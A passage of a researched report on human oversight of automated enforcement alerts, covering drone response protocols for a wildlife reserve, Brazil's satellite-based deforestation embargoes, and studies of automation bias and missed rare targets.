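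The 350 test cases were based on ten search scenarios. When the clue lay where the missing person could plausibly have gone, the program accepted 53 per cent of the plans, referred 43 per cent to a human and rejected 5 per cent. When the clue lay much further away, it accepted 26 per cent, referred 30 per cent and rejected 44 per cent. The program therefore distinguishes likely places from unlikely ones, but these percentages do not measure its accuracy, because a distant clue can be genuine.

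Acceptance rose when the researchers first updated the program's estimates with the clue. That may be right for a search, because a real glove on a distant hillside is good evidence. But the update relies on the language model's judgment that the clue is relevant, so the check is less independent. A park would make the same mistake if it let an alert raise its risk estimate for an area and then cited that estimate as confirmation of the alert.

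An enforcement agency should also reverse how both designs treat uncertainty. CAIRN gives its drones more freedom when the strategies seem about equally good, and the later program lowers its threshold for acceptance when its estimates are vague. This suits a search, where trying any of several reasonable places is better than waiting. But when it is unclear whether a person at a fence is a poacher, the drone should do less on its own.

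### What police policies specify

Some American police forces already send drones from fixed stations to emergency calls and publish their rules. Most of these rules concern authority and prohibited uses, and few concern evidence.

New York's police launch drones in response to selected emergencies, including alerts from ShotSpotter gunshot-detection microphones, according to the NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). In a non-emergency, a senior officer in a technical unit must decide whether to launch, and the unit's staff then check that policy, weather and airspace allow the flight. If they disagree, they consult the Chief of Department, the highest uniformed officer, who also rules on uses the policy did not foresee. Officers may not use a drone to immobilise a vehicle or suspect. The launch rules set no minimum reliability for alerts. That is defensible because a flight that only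 observes needs less justification, though the residents below might weigh the harm differently.

*Drone as First Responder* (2026), from the Harford County Sheriff's Office in Maryland, gives more detail on who can stop a flight and why. The pilot has the final say on safety and may refuse or end a flight because of the weather, however urgent the call. A supervisor may end any flight for safety, legal or operational reasons. Either can therefore stop a flight without the other's consent, which is a good model for any action that could hurt someone.

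The office also limits what the drone records. Pilots keep the camera pointed toward the horizon on the way to a call when practicable, and concentrate on the area of the call unless they learn of a fleeing suspect or another danger. The policy prohibits audio recording, weapons, facial recognition and general patrols. The team leader reviews the flights each month, which is useful but not an independent check.

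The San Francisco Police Department's draft *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) prohibits using drones "as a force option". In a state-and-transition model of the draft, no transition leads from watching to using force.

### Two-person rules

Harford County assigns at least two certified pilots to active operations. One flies, while the other may talk to officers on the ground, watch the weather and plan for a lost radio link. This lets the flying pilot concentrate more on the aircraft, but it does not provide a second opinion on whether the alert is real.

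The EU AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the two reviewers to check a match separately. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1 per cent, but if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays near 10 per cent.

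If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real matches, requiring two approvals loses almost 10 per cent of them. It also takes twice the staff, and a small reserve seldom has enough people to do that for every alert. Such a reserve should require a second approval only for actions it cannot easily undo, and let any one person stop an action at any stage.

### A fence alert at two in the morning

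The protocol below uses illustrative numbers and is for an imaginary reserve with a drone box beside its fence, a duty officer in the control room, a supervisor on call and a patrol at base. The fence has the same thermal cameras and ground sensors as in the earlier example, so 46 per cent of the alerts that both confirm are real. The reserve has decided that sending an armed patrol after a harmless person at night is nine times as bad as missing a poacher, so it sends a patrol only when the probability that an alert is real reaches 90 per cent.

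| Transition | Evidence required | Who may authorise | Time limit | Safe default | How to revoke | What staff log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to observation flight | Camera and ground sensor agree within a minute | Duty officer, then supervisor | 2 minutes each | Drone stays in its box | Either orders it home | Sensor data, image on screen, answer, time |
| Observation to spoken warning | Live video of a person inside the fence, no staff tag, no child | Duty officer | 3 minutes | Drone watches from a height | Officer cuts the message | Video, words and language used |
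| Observation or warning to patrol | 90% probability of poaching, and every ranger has reported a position | Duty officer and supervisor, separately | 5 minutes | Patrol stays at base | Either recalls it by radio | Both answers, reasons, words passed to the patrol |
| Patrol to stop and search | Lawful grounds that the rangers see for themselves | Patrol leader | None | Patrol keeps its distance | Leader or supervisor calls it off | Leader's report, any use of force |
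| Any state to closed | A harmless explanation, or no sighting for 30 minutes | Duty officer | End of shift | Incident stays open | Supervisor reopens it | Explanation and its source |

The duty officer once had 20 seconds to approve a low pass at a suspect. Now no transition leads to that action, and nobody at this reserve can approve it, whatever the evidence.

At two o'clock a camera and a ground sensor both indicate an intrusion, and the officer launches the drone. Its video shows someone inside the fence with a long object over one shoulder and no staff tag. Suppose the reserve's records contain similar video for 80 per cent of real intrusions and 5 per cent of false alerts. Of 100 confirmed alerts, 46 are real, and about 37 of those would produce similar video, as would about 3 of the 54 false ones. The video therefore raises the probability of poaching from 46 to about 93 per cent,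 which is just enough to send a patrol if the rest of the evidence is in order.

**The radio link fails.** Police in Clayton County, Georgia, define a "fly-away" as an interruption or complete loss of the link between the drone and its pilot (Clayton County Police Department). A protocol needs a more exact trigger, such as ten seconds without a signal. The drone then holds its height for half a minute while it tries to reconnect. If it can't, it flies home by a stored route that avoids the village and the tourist camp, and it keeps recording throughout. Any unused approval lapses, so the drone won't deliver a warning that the officer can no longer cut off. If the patrol has already left, the patrol waits at an agreed point while the supervisor tells its leader how old the last picture is.

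**Nobody answers.** If the duty officer is busy with another alert and doesn't answer within two minutes, the request passes to the supervisor. If he doesn't answer either, the drone stays in its box. The log records "unanswered" rather than "refused", and the incident stays open for the day shift to follow up on foot. The reserve may lose a rhino this way. If unanswered requests become common, the reserve needs more staff or fewer alerts. Launching the drone by default when nobody answers would only hide that problem.

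**A child comes into view.** A small figure steps out from behind the adult. A mistake could now do more harm, and the likeliest explanation may have changed too, since a family could be looking for a stray goat. Anyone watching who thinks the figure may be a child can put the incident on hold, and only the supervisor can lift the hold. The drone climbs and stays silent, because a voice from the drone could send a frightened child running into the dark. A child among elephants and lions may need help, so the supervisor may send rangers to bring the family out, telling them that this is a rescue. Poachers might learn to bring children along, but they would gain little, because the drone keeps filming and rangers can still come.

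**The suspected poacher may be a ranger.** The 93 per cent figure was calculated as if every ranger's tag worked. Suppose armed rangers cross this stretch 20 times for every armed poacher, and their tags fail 2 per cent of the time. There will then be 0.4 rangers without a working tag for each poacher, so almost three in ten of the armed people who appear untagged will be rangers. That alone brings the probability of poaching well below 90 per cent.

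The patrol cannot leave until every ranger on duty has reported a position by radio. A ranger who doesn't answer might be the figure on the screen, so the patrol stays at base until that ranger is found. If the ranger is found only after the patrol has left, the supervisor recalls the patrol, and the reserve reviews the incident the next day as a near miss even though nobody was hurt. Describing the figure over the radio as "person with a long object, not identified" rather than "armed poacher" makes it easier for the patrol to recognise a colleague.

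### Objections to written rules

The table allows the officer and supervisor up to four minutes before the first flight. Rangers may well complain that this is too slow, since poachers can cover a lot of ground in that time, but four minutes is the maximum, and a répondse can come sooner. A drone flying at 22 metres per second takes about two and a quarter minutes to cover three kilometres, so an answer within 30 seconds adds roughly a fifth to the flight time. Automated checks take time too. In the CAIRN simulation, each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages took between two and a half and four minutes, though newer models may well be faster.

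The reserve can save more time by having rangers dress, load the vehicle and drive to a waiting point inside the reserve while the drone is still in the air, since all of that is easy to undo. If rhinos still die because of delays, the agency can include those deaths in k, the cost of checking, and drop any check that isn't worth it. How long people take to review an alert is a large, separate question.

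Leaks are harder to prevent. Poachers who learn that a drone returns to base when its link fails have a reason to jam the link, and Kuiper and colleagues suspect that corrupt staff near Kruger have already passed on the positions of cameras and patrols. Even without corruption, published rules can reveal when drones are unlikely to fly. Under Harford County's published policy, for example, drones should not normally launch when gusts exceed 30 miles an hour.

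Most of what the public needs to know is of little use to a poacher. A reserve can publish who decides, what the drone may never do, how long it keeps footage and where to complain, while keeping sensor positions, flight routes and time limits secret. Some American police forces go further and put flight data on public dashboards, according to CJTTEC. Since staff will leak some of the secret details, the protocol should still work against someone who has read it. For example, a poacher may know that jamming sends the drone home, but using a jammer also lets control room staff know that someone is there.

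The strongest objection to these rules is that people will skip them in an emergency. An officer who watches a man raise a rifle at a rhino will not want to wait for a supervisor's approval. If the protocol has no lawful shortcut, she will invent one, and she may later use it when there is less need.

The shortcut should be written down as a transition. Harford County does this for bad weather, when a drone may launch outside the normal limits only in urgent circumstances and with the team leader's approval. A reserve could let the duty officer send a patrol on her own authority if she sees an animal or a person under attack, provided that she still calls the rangers for their positions, gives her reason aloud on the recorded radio channel and explains it to the supervisor within a day. The shortcut would remove one signature but leave the legal limits on force unchanged. Managers should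 count how often staff use it. If a third of all patrols leave as emergencies, either the ordinary procedure is too slow or the officers have stopped taking it seriously.

The agency can build some limits into the drone's software, as with CAIRN's safety envelope, so that nobody can skip them under pressure. A ban on low flights over the village usually works well this way, but it would also stop the drone from searching there for a child who goes missing at night. So the agency also has to decide in advance which of the fixed limits a supervisor may lift, and for how long.

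## What happened when Brazil began sanctioning from satellite alerts?

Brazil has applied rules of this kind to thousands of cases. Its main federal environmental agency, IBAMA, has issued remote embargoes on illegally cleared land since 2016, using satellite images instead of site visits. The agency can lift a mistaken embargo, but the order takes effect at once, and a farmer can lose loans and buyers as a result. Supporters credit the method with helping to halve deforestation in the Amazon. Many farmers see it as punishment without a hearing, and in May 2026 the lower house of Congress voted to make IBAMA hear them first.

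### From an alert to an embargo

DETER, a system run by Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, searches satellite images for new clearings and sends alerts to IBAMA. IBAMA also uses alerts from Planet, an American satellite company, and JJ-FAST, a Japanese radar system, according to its slides *Remote Monitoring in Combating Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Freitas, 2024).

The table combines these slides with Mongabay's account of the agents' work and a guide to remote embargoes launched by MapBiomas (2022), a Brazilian land-mapping network. The guide drew on the experience of federal and state agencies.

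| Step | What happens | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | DETER finds a recent clearing and sends an alert | The monitoring system |
| Property match | IBAMA links the clearing to a property in the Rural Environmental Registry, if there is one | Agent, using a database |
| Licence check | The agent looks for a permit to clear the land, and for earlier fines and embargoes | Agent |
| Comparison | The agency compares images from before and after the clearing and draws a map | Agent, probably with software |
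| Decision | The agent issues the embargo from the office | Agent |
| Publication | IBAMA notifies the owner and puts the land on a public list | Agency |
| Loss of credit and buyers | Banks refuse loans, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may refuse the produce | Banks and companies |
| Appeal | The owner contests the embargo, which is already in force | Officials, then possibly judges |

An alert has no legal effect until an agent acts on it, so a person is involved in imposing the embargo. The agent has less influence over the embargo's later effects. A bank only needs to find the property on the public list, and the loan officer has no reason to recheck the images.

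MapBiomas wants the process to run "in the most automatic way possible" so that agencies can act on far more clearings. Of the more than 200,000 alerts it validated between 2019 and 2021, 98 per cent showed signs of illegality, but authorities had taken any action on only 7 per cent. The clearings they acted on were larger on average and made up 27 per cent of the deforested area.

The property match is probably the easiest step to get wrong. Owners declare their own boundaries in the registry, so a clearing may fall inside two overlapping claims or on the wrong side of a badly drawn line. The guide has separate procedures for unregistered land and for the territories of traditional peoples.

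### Why these alerts are more reliable than a fence alarm

A satellite alert about a clearing has a large advantage over a thermal camera's alert about a poacher. According to Mongabay, around 90 per cent of Amazon felling is illegal, so the base rate of offences is far higher than in the hypothetical fence example. Cleared forest also stays cleared, so an agent has time to compare several images.

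The licence check is a good second step because a permit database does not share the satellite's errors. Suppose 100 real clearings include ten with valid permits, and the database is missing one of those permits. An agent who embargoes every clearing without a permit on file will issue 91 embargoes, one of them wrong. At that rate, roughly 2,000 remote embargoes a year would include about 22 mistakes. These numbers are illustrative and leave out errors about boundaries, dates and ownership.

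Looking at the images for longer would not prevent the mistake in this example, because the forest really is gone. The owner is the person most likely to have the missing permit.

### What the agency gained

Jair Schmitt, IBAMA's director of environmental protection and acting president, told Mongabay that the agency issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering some 500,000 hectares. It issues about half of them remotely.

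| | In the field | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes per agent per day | 2 on average | Up to 10 |
| Cost per hectare | About 50 reais | 3.54 reais |

The remote method therefore costs about a fourteenth as much per hectare. The speed comparison is less exact because one figure is an average and the other is a maximum. Even so, an agent who issues ten embargoes in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, far more than 20 seconds and probably enough to look up a permit and compare two images.

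The figures also imply that IBAMA could check remote embargoes more carefully and still spend less time on them than on field embargoes. At the top speed, 2,000 remote embargoes take 200 working days, or roughly one agent's year. If a second agent repeated every check, the total would be 400 days, compared with 1,000 days for the same embargoes in the field.

Working from satellite alerts lets IBAMA sanction many properties at once. Freitas reports that one operation, "Remote Control", produced 999 embargoes on 280,100 hectares and fines of 977.8 million reais. In Altamira, a municipality in the state of Pará where deforestation is severe, IBAMA embargoed 544 rural properties. Politicians and farmers from Pará travelled to Brasília in May 2025 to protest, and Mongabay attributes the bill against remote embargoes to their anger.

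It matters to an owner in Altamira whether an agent examined his property individually or confirmed a long list prepared by software. We can't tell from the total of 544 embargoes which method the agents used, because either could have produced it.

### Numbers that disagree

Brazil has too few inspectors to visit every clearing, though published counts differ. One Mongabay article gives IBAMA 750 inspectors for the whole country, while another says Brazil has about 1,250 agents to patrol the forest. The lower figure fits the official trend better, since the number of IBAMA environmental agents fell from 1,311 in 2010 to 743 in 2019, according to *Marked non-compliance with deforestation embargoes in the Brazilian Amazon* (Silva, 2022). The higher figure may include other agencies or be out of date.

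Reports also differ on how often DETER processes images. The second Mongabay article says every 15 days, but the system's name describes its detection as "in real time". These may describe different things, because a system can send daily alerts about different parts of the forest and still take two weeks to get a clear view of the same farm. An owner who clears land just after a usable image is taken could then have two weeks before anyone notices, or longer if clouds block the view.

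The embargo counts are harder to reconcile. IBAMA issued 3,520 embargoes for deforestation between January and September 2025, 60 per cent of them in the Amazon. The Amazon embargoes come to about 2,100 in nine months, a rate of 2,800 a year, compared with Schmitt's 4,000. His figure may refer to another year or include embargoes for other offences.

Schmitt also warned that the bill could jeopardise about 70 per cent of IBAMA's actions in the Amazon. According to the first article, agents use precautionary measures of all kinds, including seizing and destroying machinery, in 70 per cent of raids, so the figure is not the share that depends on satellites.

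### How many embargoes are wrong?

Schmitt gives the number, area and cost of remote embargoes, but not how many IBAMA later lifted as mistaken. The bill's supporters in the Chamber, who described farmers waking up to find their land embargoed, gave no error rate either. MapBiomas's 98 per cent figure is for alerts with signs of illegality. It is useful evidence about the base rate, but it does not establish that any particular owner broke the law.

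Successful appeals would be an imperfect substitute for an error rate, since an owner may win because the agency missed a deadline or lose because he could not afford a lawyer. The appeals process has also had problems. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, state superintendents ruled first on notices of environmental offences and IBAMA's president heard appeals, according to the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation. Some superintendents lacked the qualifications for the job, and the one in Acre had been a lawyer for people accused of environmental offences. A compulsory conciliation stage was created in 2019, but more than two years later no conciliation hearings had been recorded for Amazon vegetation cases.

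IBAMA could measure its error rate directly by sending inspectors to a random sample of remotely embargoed properties. Visiting 200 would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent (about two mistakes) from one of 10 per cent (about 20). At the field rate of two properties a day, the visits would take about 100 agent-days.

### Did the embargoes reduce deforestation?

Deforestation in the Amazon has halved since President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office at the start of 2023. From August 2025 to July 2026, the area under DETER alerts was the smallest since the current series began in 2016, according to Brasil de Fato's *Com menor nível de alertas de desmatamento na Amazônia, ambientalistas defendem fiscalização* (2026). Márcio Astrini, head of the Climate Observatory, a Brazilian network of environmental groups, told Mongabay that remote embargoes contributed to these declines.

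Sanctions based on satellite alerts may well have reduced deforestation, but IBAMA changed several things at once. Freitas lists four other strategies: seizing cattle on embargoed land, blocking illegal timber in the electronic permit system, destroying offenders' equipment in Indigenous territories, and keeping staff at ten bases in the worst-affected areas. The change of government also brought more political support for enforcement.

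Before 2023, the power to issue embargoes remotely was not enough to curb deforestation. IBAMA already had this power when deforestation rose by 47 per cent between 2018 and 2020. The Climate Policy Initiative reports that recorded offences against vegetation fell by 56 per cent over the same period. It also estimates that IBAMA's monitoring and enforcement saved 270,000 square kilometres of forest between 2007 and 2016. This is strong evidence for enforcement as a whole, but nearly all of it comes from before the agency began using satellite images to issue embargoes.

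Evidence on older embargoes is discouraging. Silva and colleagues sampled 1,289 of the 6,972 embargoes that IBAMA imposed for deforestation between 2008 and 2017, and examined satellite images of the land from 2017 to 2019. Forest was recovering on only 13.1 per cent of the sampled areas, while 80.9 per cent were cattle pasture and 6 per cent were crops. They classified each area from a single point at its centre, so they could have missed some recovery near the edges, but that is unlikely to explain such a low recovery rate.

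The study attributes this to a lack of follow-up, since agents seldom returned. Satellites could also help with follow-up by showing whether cattle are still grazing on embargoed land. Even when an owner ignores an embargo, it may deter neighbours who see him lose his loans, but the study did not measure this effect.

Researchers could use the method of the dehorning study near Kruger to compare new clearing in places such as Altamira with clearing in similar municipalities that IBAMA reached later.

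### Machinery burned in the forest

Embargoes are one of several precautionary measures, some of which an agency cannot reverse. In raids on illegal mines, agents often burn dredges and excavators because removing them from the forest is too difficult. Wallace Lopes, who represents the agents' association, told Mongabay that if agents left the machines behind, miners would be using them again "within 10 minutes". Freitas's slides list 550 mining rafts, 150 excavators and 35 aircraft among the equipment that IBAMA seized or destroyed.

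An agent who burns an excavator has seen it where it should not be, which is better evidence than a satellite alert, but nobody can return the excavator if its owner later wins his case. Remote embargoes rely on less direct evidence but are easier to undo.

Field work is also dangerous. In March 2025 about 30 people ambushed five agents during an operation against illegal logging in the state of Amazonas. The attackers set fire to a vehicle, and the agents hid in the forest to escape gunfire. Any rule that requires more inspectors to visit clearings exposes more of them to the risk of attack.

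### Should the owner hear first?

Marussa Boldrin, who steered the bill through the Chamber, argued that satellite images cannot replace the constitutional right to a full defence. According to O Liberal's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental*, she complained that farmers were losing the use of their land without an inspection or a chance to respond. Her argument is strongest when the agency has made a mistake that the owner could have corrected quickly by sending a permit.

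IBAMA's defenders reply that notice gives an offender time to finish clearing. Observatório do Clima's *Riscos da ofensiva legislativa contra a proteção ambiental* (2026), a briefing from Astrini's network, adds that much illegal clearing takes place on public land that invaders have seized, where the registered owner is unknown or does not exist. The agency would then have to notify someone it cannot identify before it could protect the land.

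Marina Silva, the former environment minister, compared the proposal to a rule that a speeding fine is valid only if an officer hands it to the driver in person. The comparison is a good answer to people who distrust remote evidence, but it is less helpful on timing, because a driver can usually contest a fine before paying it, while an embargo takes effect before the farmer can respond.

The two sides also disagree about what an embargo is. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.189, de 20 de setembro de 2024* (2024) distinguishes "sanctions" from "precautionary administrative measures", and an agency can more easily justify acting first if it is preventing damage rather than punishing. IBAMA treats embargoes as precautionary, but Freitas's slides first describe them as one of the agency's "two main administrative sanctions" and, a few slides later, as a preventive measure. Lopes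 told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5 per cent of the value of their fines and that the precautionary measures are what really trouble them. This explains why the agency relies on embargoes, but it also supports the farmers' complaint that the punishment comes before the hearing.

In *Entre a segurança jurídica e a proteção ambiental*, the environmental lawyer Silva (2026) accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in a prior defence but fears that slower enforcement would allow irreversible damage. He wants better safeguards for owners without making enforcement less efficient.

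The agency could time an embargo according to how much harm a delay would do. By the time a satellite detects a clearing, those trees are already down, so an embargo can prevent only further clearing and profitable use of the land. If successive images show the clearing growing, or if nobody can identify an owner, the agency has good reason to impose the embargo immediately and hear objections within days. If the clearing stopped months ago and the owner is known, a week's notice would do the forest little harm and might turn up a missing permit. The owner could use that week to sell cattle or take out a loan, so the agency might ask banks to hold new loans until it decides.

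### What the Chamber voted for

The bill that farmers' representatives promoted is PL 2.564/2025, by congressman Lucio Mosquini. The Chamber of Deputies passed it on 20 May 2026. Mongabay reported that "Congress" had passed it, but the Senate had not voted, according to the last line of the same article. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2026), the Senate's record of the bill, shows that it arrived in June and must go through the justice committee and then the environment committee. On 18 August the justice committee assigned it to Senator Jaques Wagner to write the report.

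The version of the bill that the Chamber passed no longer expressly bans embargoes based only on satellite images, according to Observatório do Clima, which opposes the bill. It would instead require the agency, when it relies on remote detection, to notify the owner and let him submit explanations and documents before it imposes an embargo. The clause, quoted by Correio Braziliense, gives him a "reasonable" time to respond but does not define it, and a five-day deadline would have very different effects from a two-month one. Many accounts overstate these requirements by describing a ban on satellite-only embargoes, and Mongabay says inspectors would have to visit the site before taking immediate action.

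The bill would also void proceedings in which a precautionary measure serves as an early sanction. Since an embargo costs the owner money from the first day, lawyers could use this clause against almost any embargo. Observatório do Clima warns that it could also allow legal challenges to credit restrictions and to companies' agreements not to buy from deforested land.

A separate bill, PL 6.531/2025, sets rules for bringing embargoed rural land back into compliance. The Senate passed it on 2 September 2026 and sent it to the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026).

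### Would IBAMA pass a human-validation test?

The bill PL 1.297/2026 would create a national system to collect data from satellites, sensors and drones and issue early warnings of fires and deforestation. The Senate's science committee approved it on 4 November 2026 and sent it to the environment committee, according to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026).

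The original bill gave alerts the force of expert evidence. Senator Esperidião Amin rewrote it to make them only supplementary evidence, which the accused may challenge. Under his version, automated systems could not be the sole ground for a sanction, embargo, seizure or credit restriction, and a person would have to validate each one beforehand. The authorities would need an up-to-date match with the official registers before linking environmental data to a named farmer or property.

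IBAMA's procedure, as Mongabay and Freitas describe it, would probably satisfy the bill, which bars reliance on automated systems alone. An agent checks for a permit and decides whether to issue the embargo, and the evidence includes an image comparison and a search of other databases as well as the alert. The bill does not require a site visit, though a lawyer could object that all of this evidence is digital. A similar question arises in European law about decisions that are "solely" automated.

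The result would be less certain if the agency followed MapBiomas's advice to automate as much as possible. Software could match each clearing to a property, search for a permit and draft the embargo, leaving an agent to approve a hundred drafts in an afternoon. At three minutes per draft, she could do little more than look for obvious errors, and the property match would be especially hard to check.

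Credit rules may be further from meeting the test than the embargoes. Since 1 April 2026, rural lending has depended on data from PRODES, the space institute's other deforestation-monitoring programme, although the National Monetary Council revised the rule in May. A bank could therefore refuse a loan because of a satellite record no IBAMA agent had examined. If the bill's protection extends to decisions by banks, someone would have to validate that record first. If it covers only public authorities, a farmer could be refused a loan without human review, even if a person had reviewed his embargo.

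The two bills would help catch different mistakes. An agent who validates the evidence can notice that the cleared patch lies outside the farm's boundary, while an owner who receives notice can produce a permit missing from the database. Brazil could require both, or could require validation in every case and prior notice only where delay would do little harm. Either way, it would help to know how often agents review an alert and decide against an embargo.

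## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Brazil's bill on automated monitoring would require a person to validate every sanction before it is imposed, but this helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, though mostly with students, soldiers, pilots and radiologists rather than rangers. The subjects caught some errors, but they also followed wrong alerts, overlooked events the machine had not reported, and lost attention during long watches. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another.

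### Following a wrong alert, or waiting for a missing one

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong alert or recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alert came (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error on a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that they split 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was usually right. Both groups also had ordinary instruments, which were always right.

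When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded about 59 per cent of the time, while students with only the instruments responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. An officer who approves a patrol from an alert while live video plays on the next screen is in much the same position, because she could check the video but the alert gives her a reason not to.

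*Automation*, a report on the same line of research, found that the aid did modestly improve performance on events where it made no error. Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If it raised the response rate from 97 to 99 per cent on the events it reported, but the rate fell to 59 per cent on those it missed, the aid would lower the overall rate once it missed more than one event in 20.

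Omissions are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead managers about the causes of these errors. Managers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. An officer with 40 cameras may sensibly spend her time on the three that have raised alerts and miss a man on another camera, even if she doesn't trust the software too much.

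### Losing attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth built a test using a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps and occasionally made a double step. Military personnel watched the dial for up to two hours and reported the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

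Automation bias cannot explain the decline, because the clock test involved no automated advice. Such a decline is a particular problem for a human on the loop, whose whole job may be to watch a drone fly itself and intervene on the rare occasion when it makes a mistake. By the time she needs to act, she may have been watching for an hour without making a decision.

### Missing what is rare

Even fresh reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed volunteers pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects and asked whether each picture contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

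Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave the same mammograms to specialists in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers when these were as rare as in ordinary screening, but only 12 per cent when they were common. The effect was stronger among players of a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

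Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections but also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner when they see none. Cox contrasts this low-prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people count more things as targets as real ones become scarce. An officer subject to the second effect might start to mistake herders for poachers during a quiet month.

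People also miss more targets when the description is vague. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, people missed 37.5 per cent of the category targets and only 5 per cent of the specific objects. "A person inside the fence without a staff tag" is therefore probably a better instruction to an officer than "anything suspicious".

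Automation bias may lead an officer whose alerts are usually right to approve a false one without checking. Where real intruders are rare and most alerts are false, an officer may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real one.

The earlier fence example shows how a better sensor can also improve the human review. About 4 per cent of the thermal cameras' alerts were real. At that rate, the results of Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the officer would miss 16 to 30 per cent of the real alerts and catch 70 to 84 per cent. With ground sensors, 46 per cent of the alerts she sees are real, so she might miss only about 7 per cent of the real ones. The sensors discard 5 per cent of the real alerts before she sees them, but she would still catch about 88 per cent of the total. These percentages come from a laboratory and will not hold exactly at a fence, but the agency may well catch more poachers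 by showing its officers fewer false alerts.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice under time pressure. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

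The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, a peak of 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know a little about AI are overconfident and trust it more than people who know nothing, and that experts have learned its limits.

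That explanation is plausible, but the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People at the top of the scale may have been better at recognising bad advice, or just more stubborn. Very few were experts, as only 25 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Better evidence comes from participants who did badly in the practice rounds. Among them, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, with the share of correct outcomes rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting without making them better reviewers, and an agency should test them after the course as well as before it.

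### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed they were under attack.

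People could have prevented the launch in both cases. According to Paul Scharre, the first crew decided to fire at the Tornado, while the second battery was in automatic mode and launched once its crew had made it ready. The first crew was therefore in the loop, while the second was on the loop.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. The operators saw a track that the computer had already labelled as a threat. They had to decide quickly, without good independent evidence or a working identification system that might have corrected the label. A park would reproduce this situation if it sent an officer an alert marked "armed poacher" and left her to confirm it while the tags that identify its staff were out of order.

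Fifteen years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). A rule telling operators always to distrust the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

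### What recent experiments add

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

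The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. AI background did not significantly predict errors in this smaller sample. That seems inconsistent with the curve found in the larger sample, although a straight-line test can miss a curve.

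Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This figure is less convincing because it seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The number of rounds behind it is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice.

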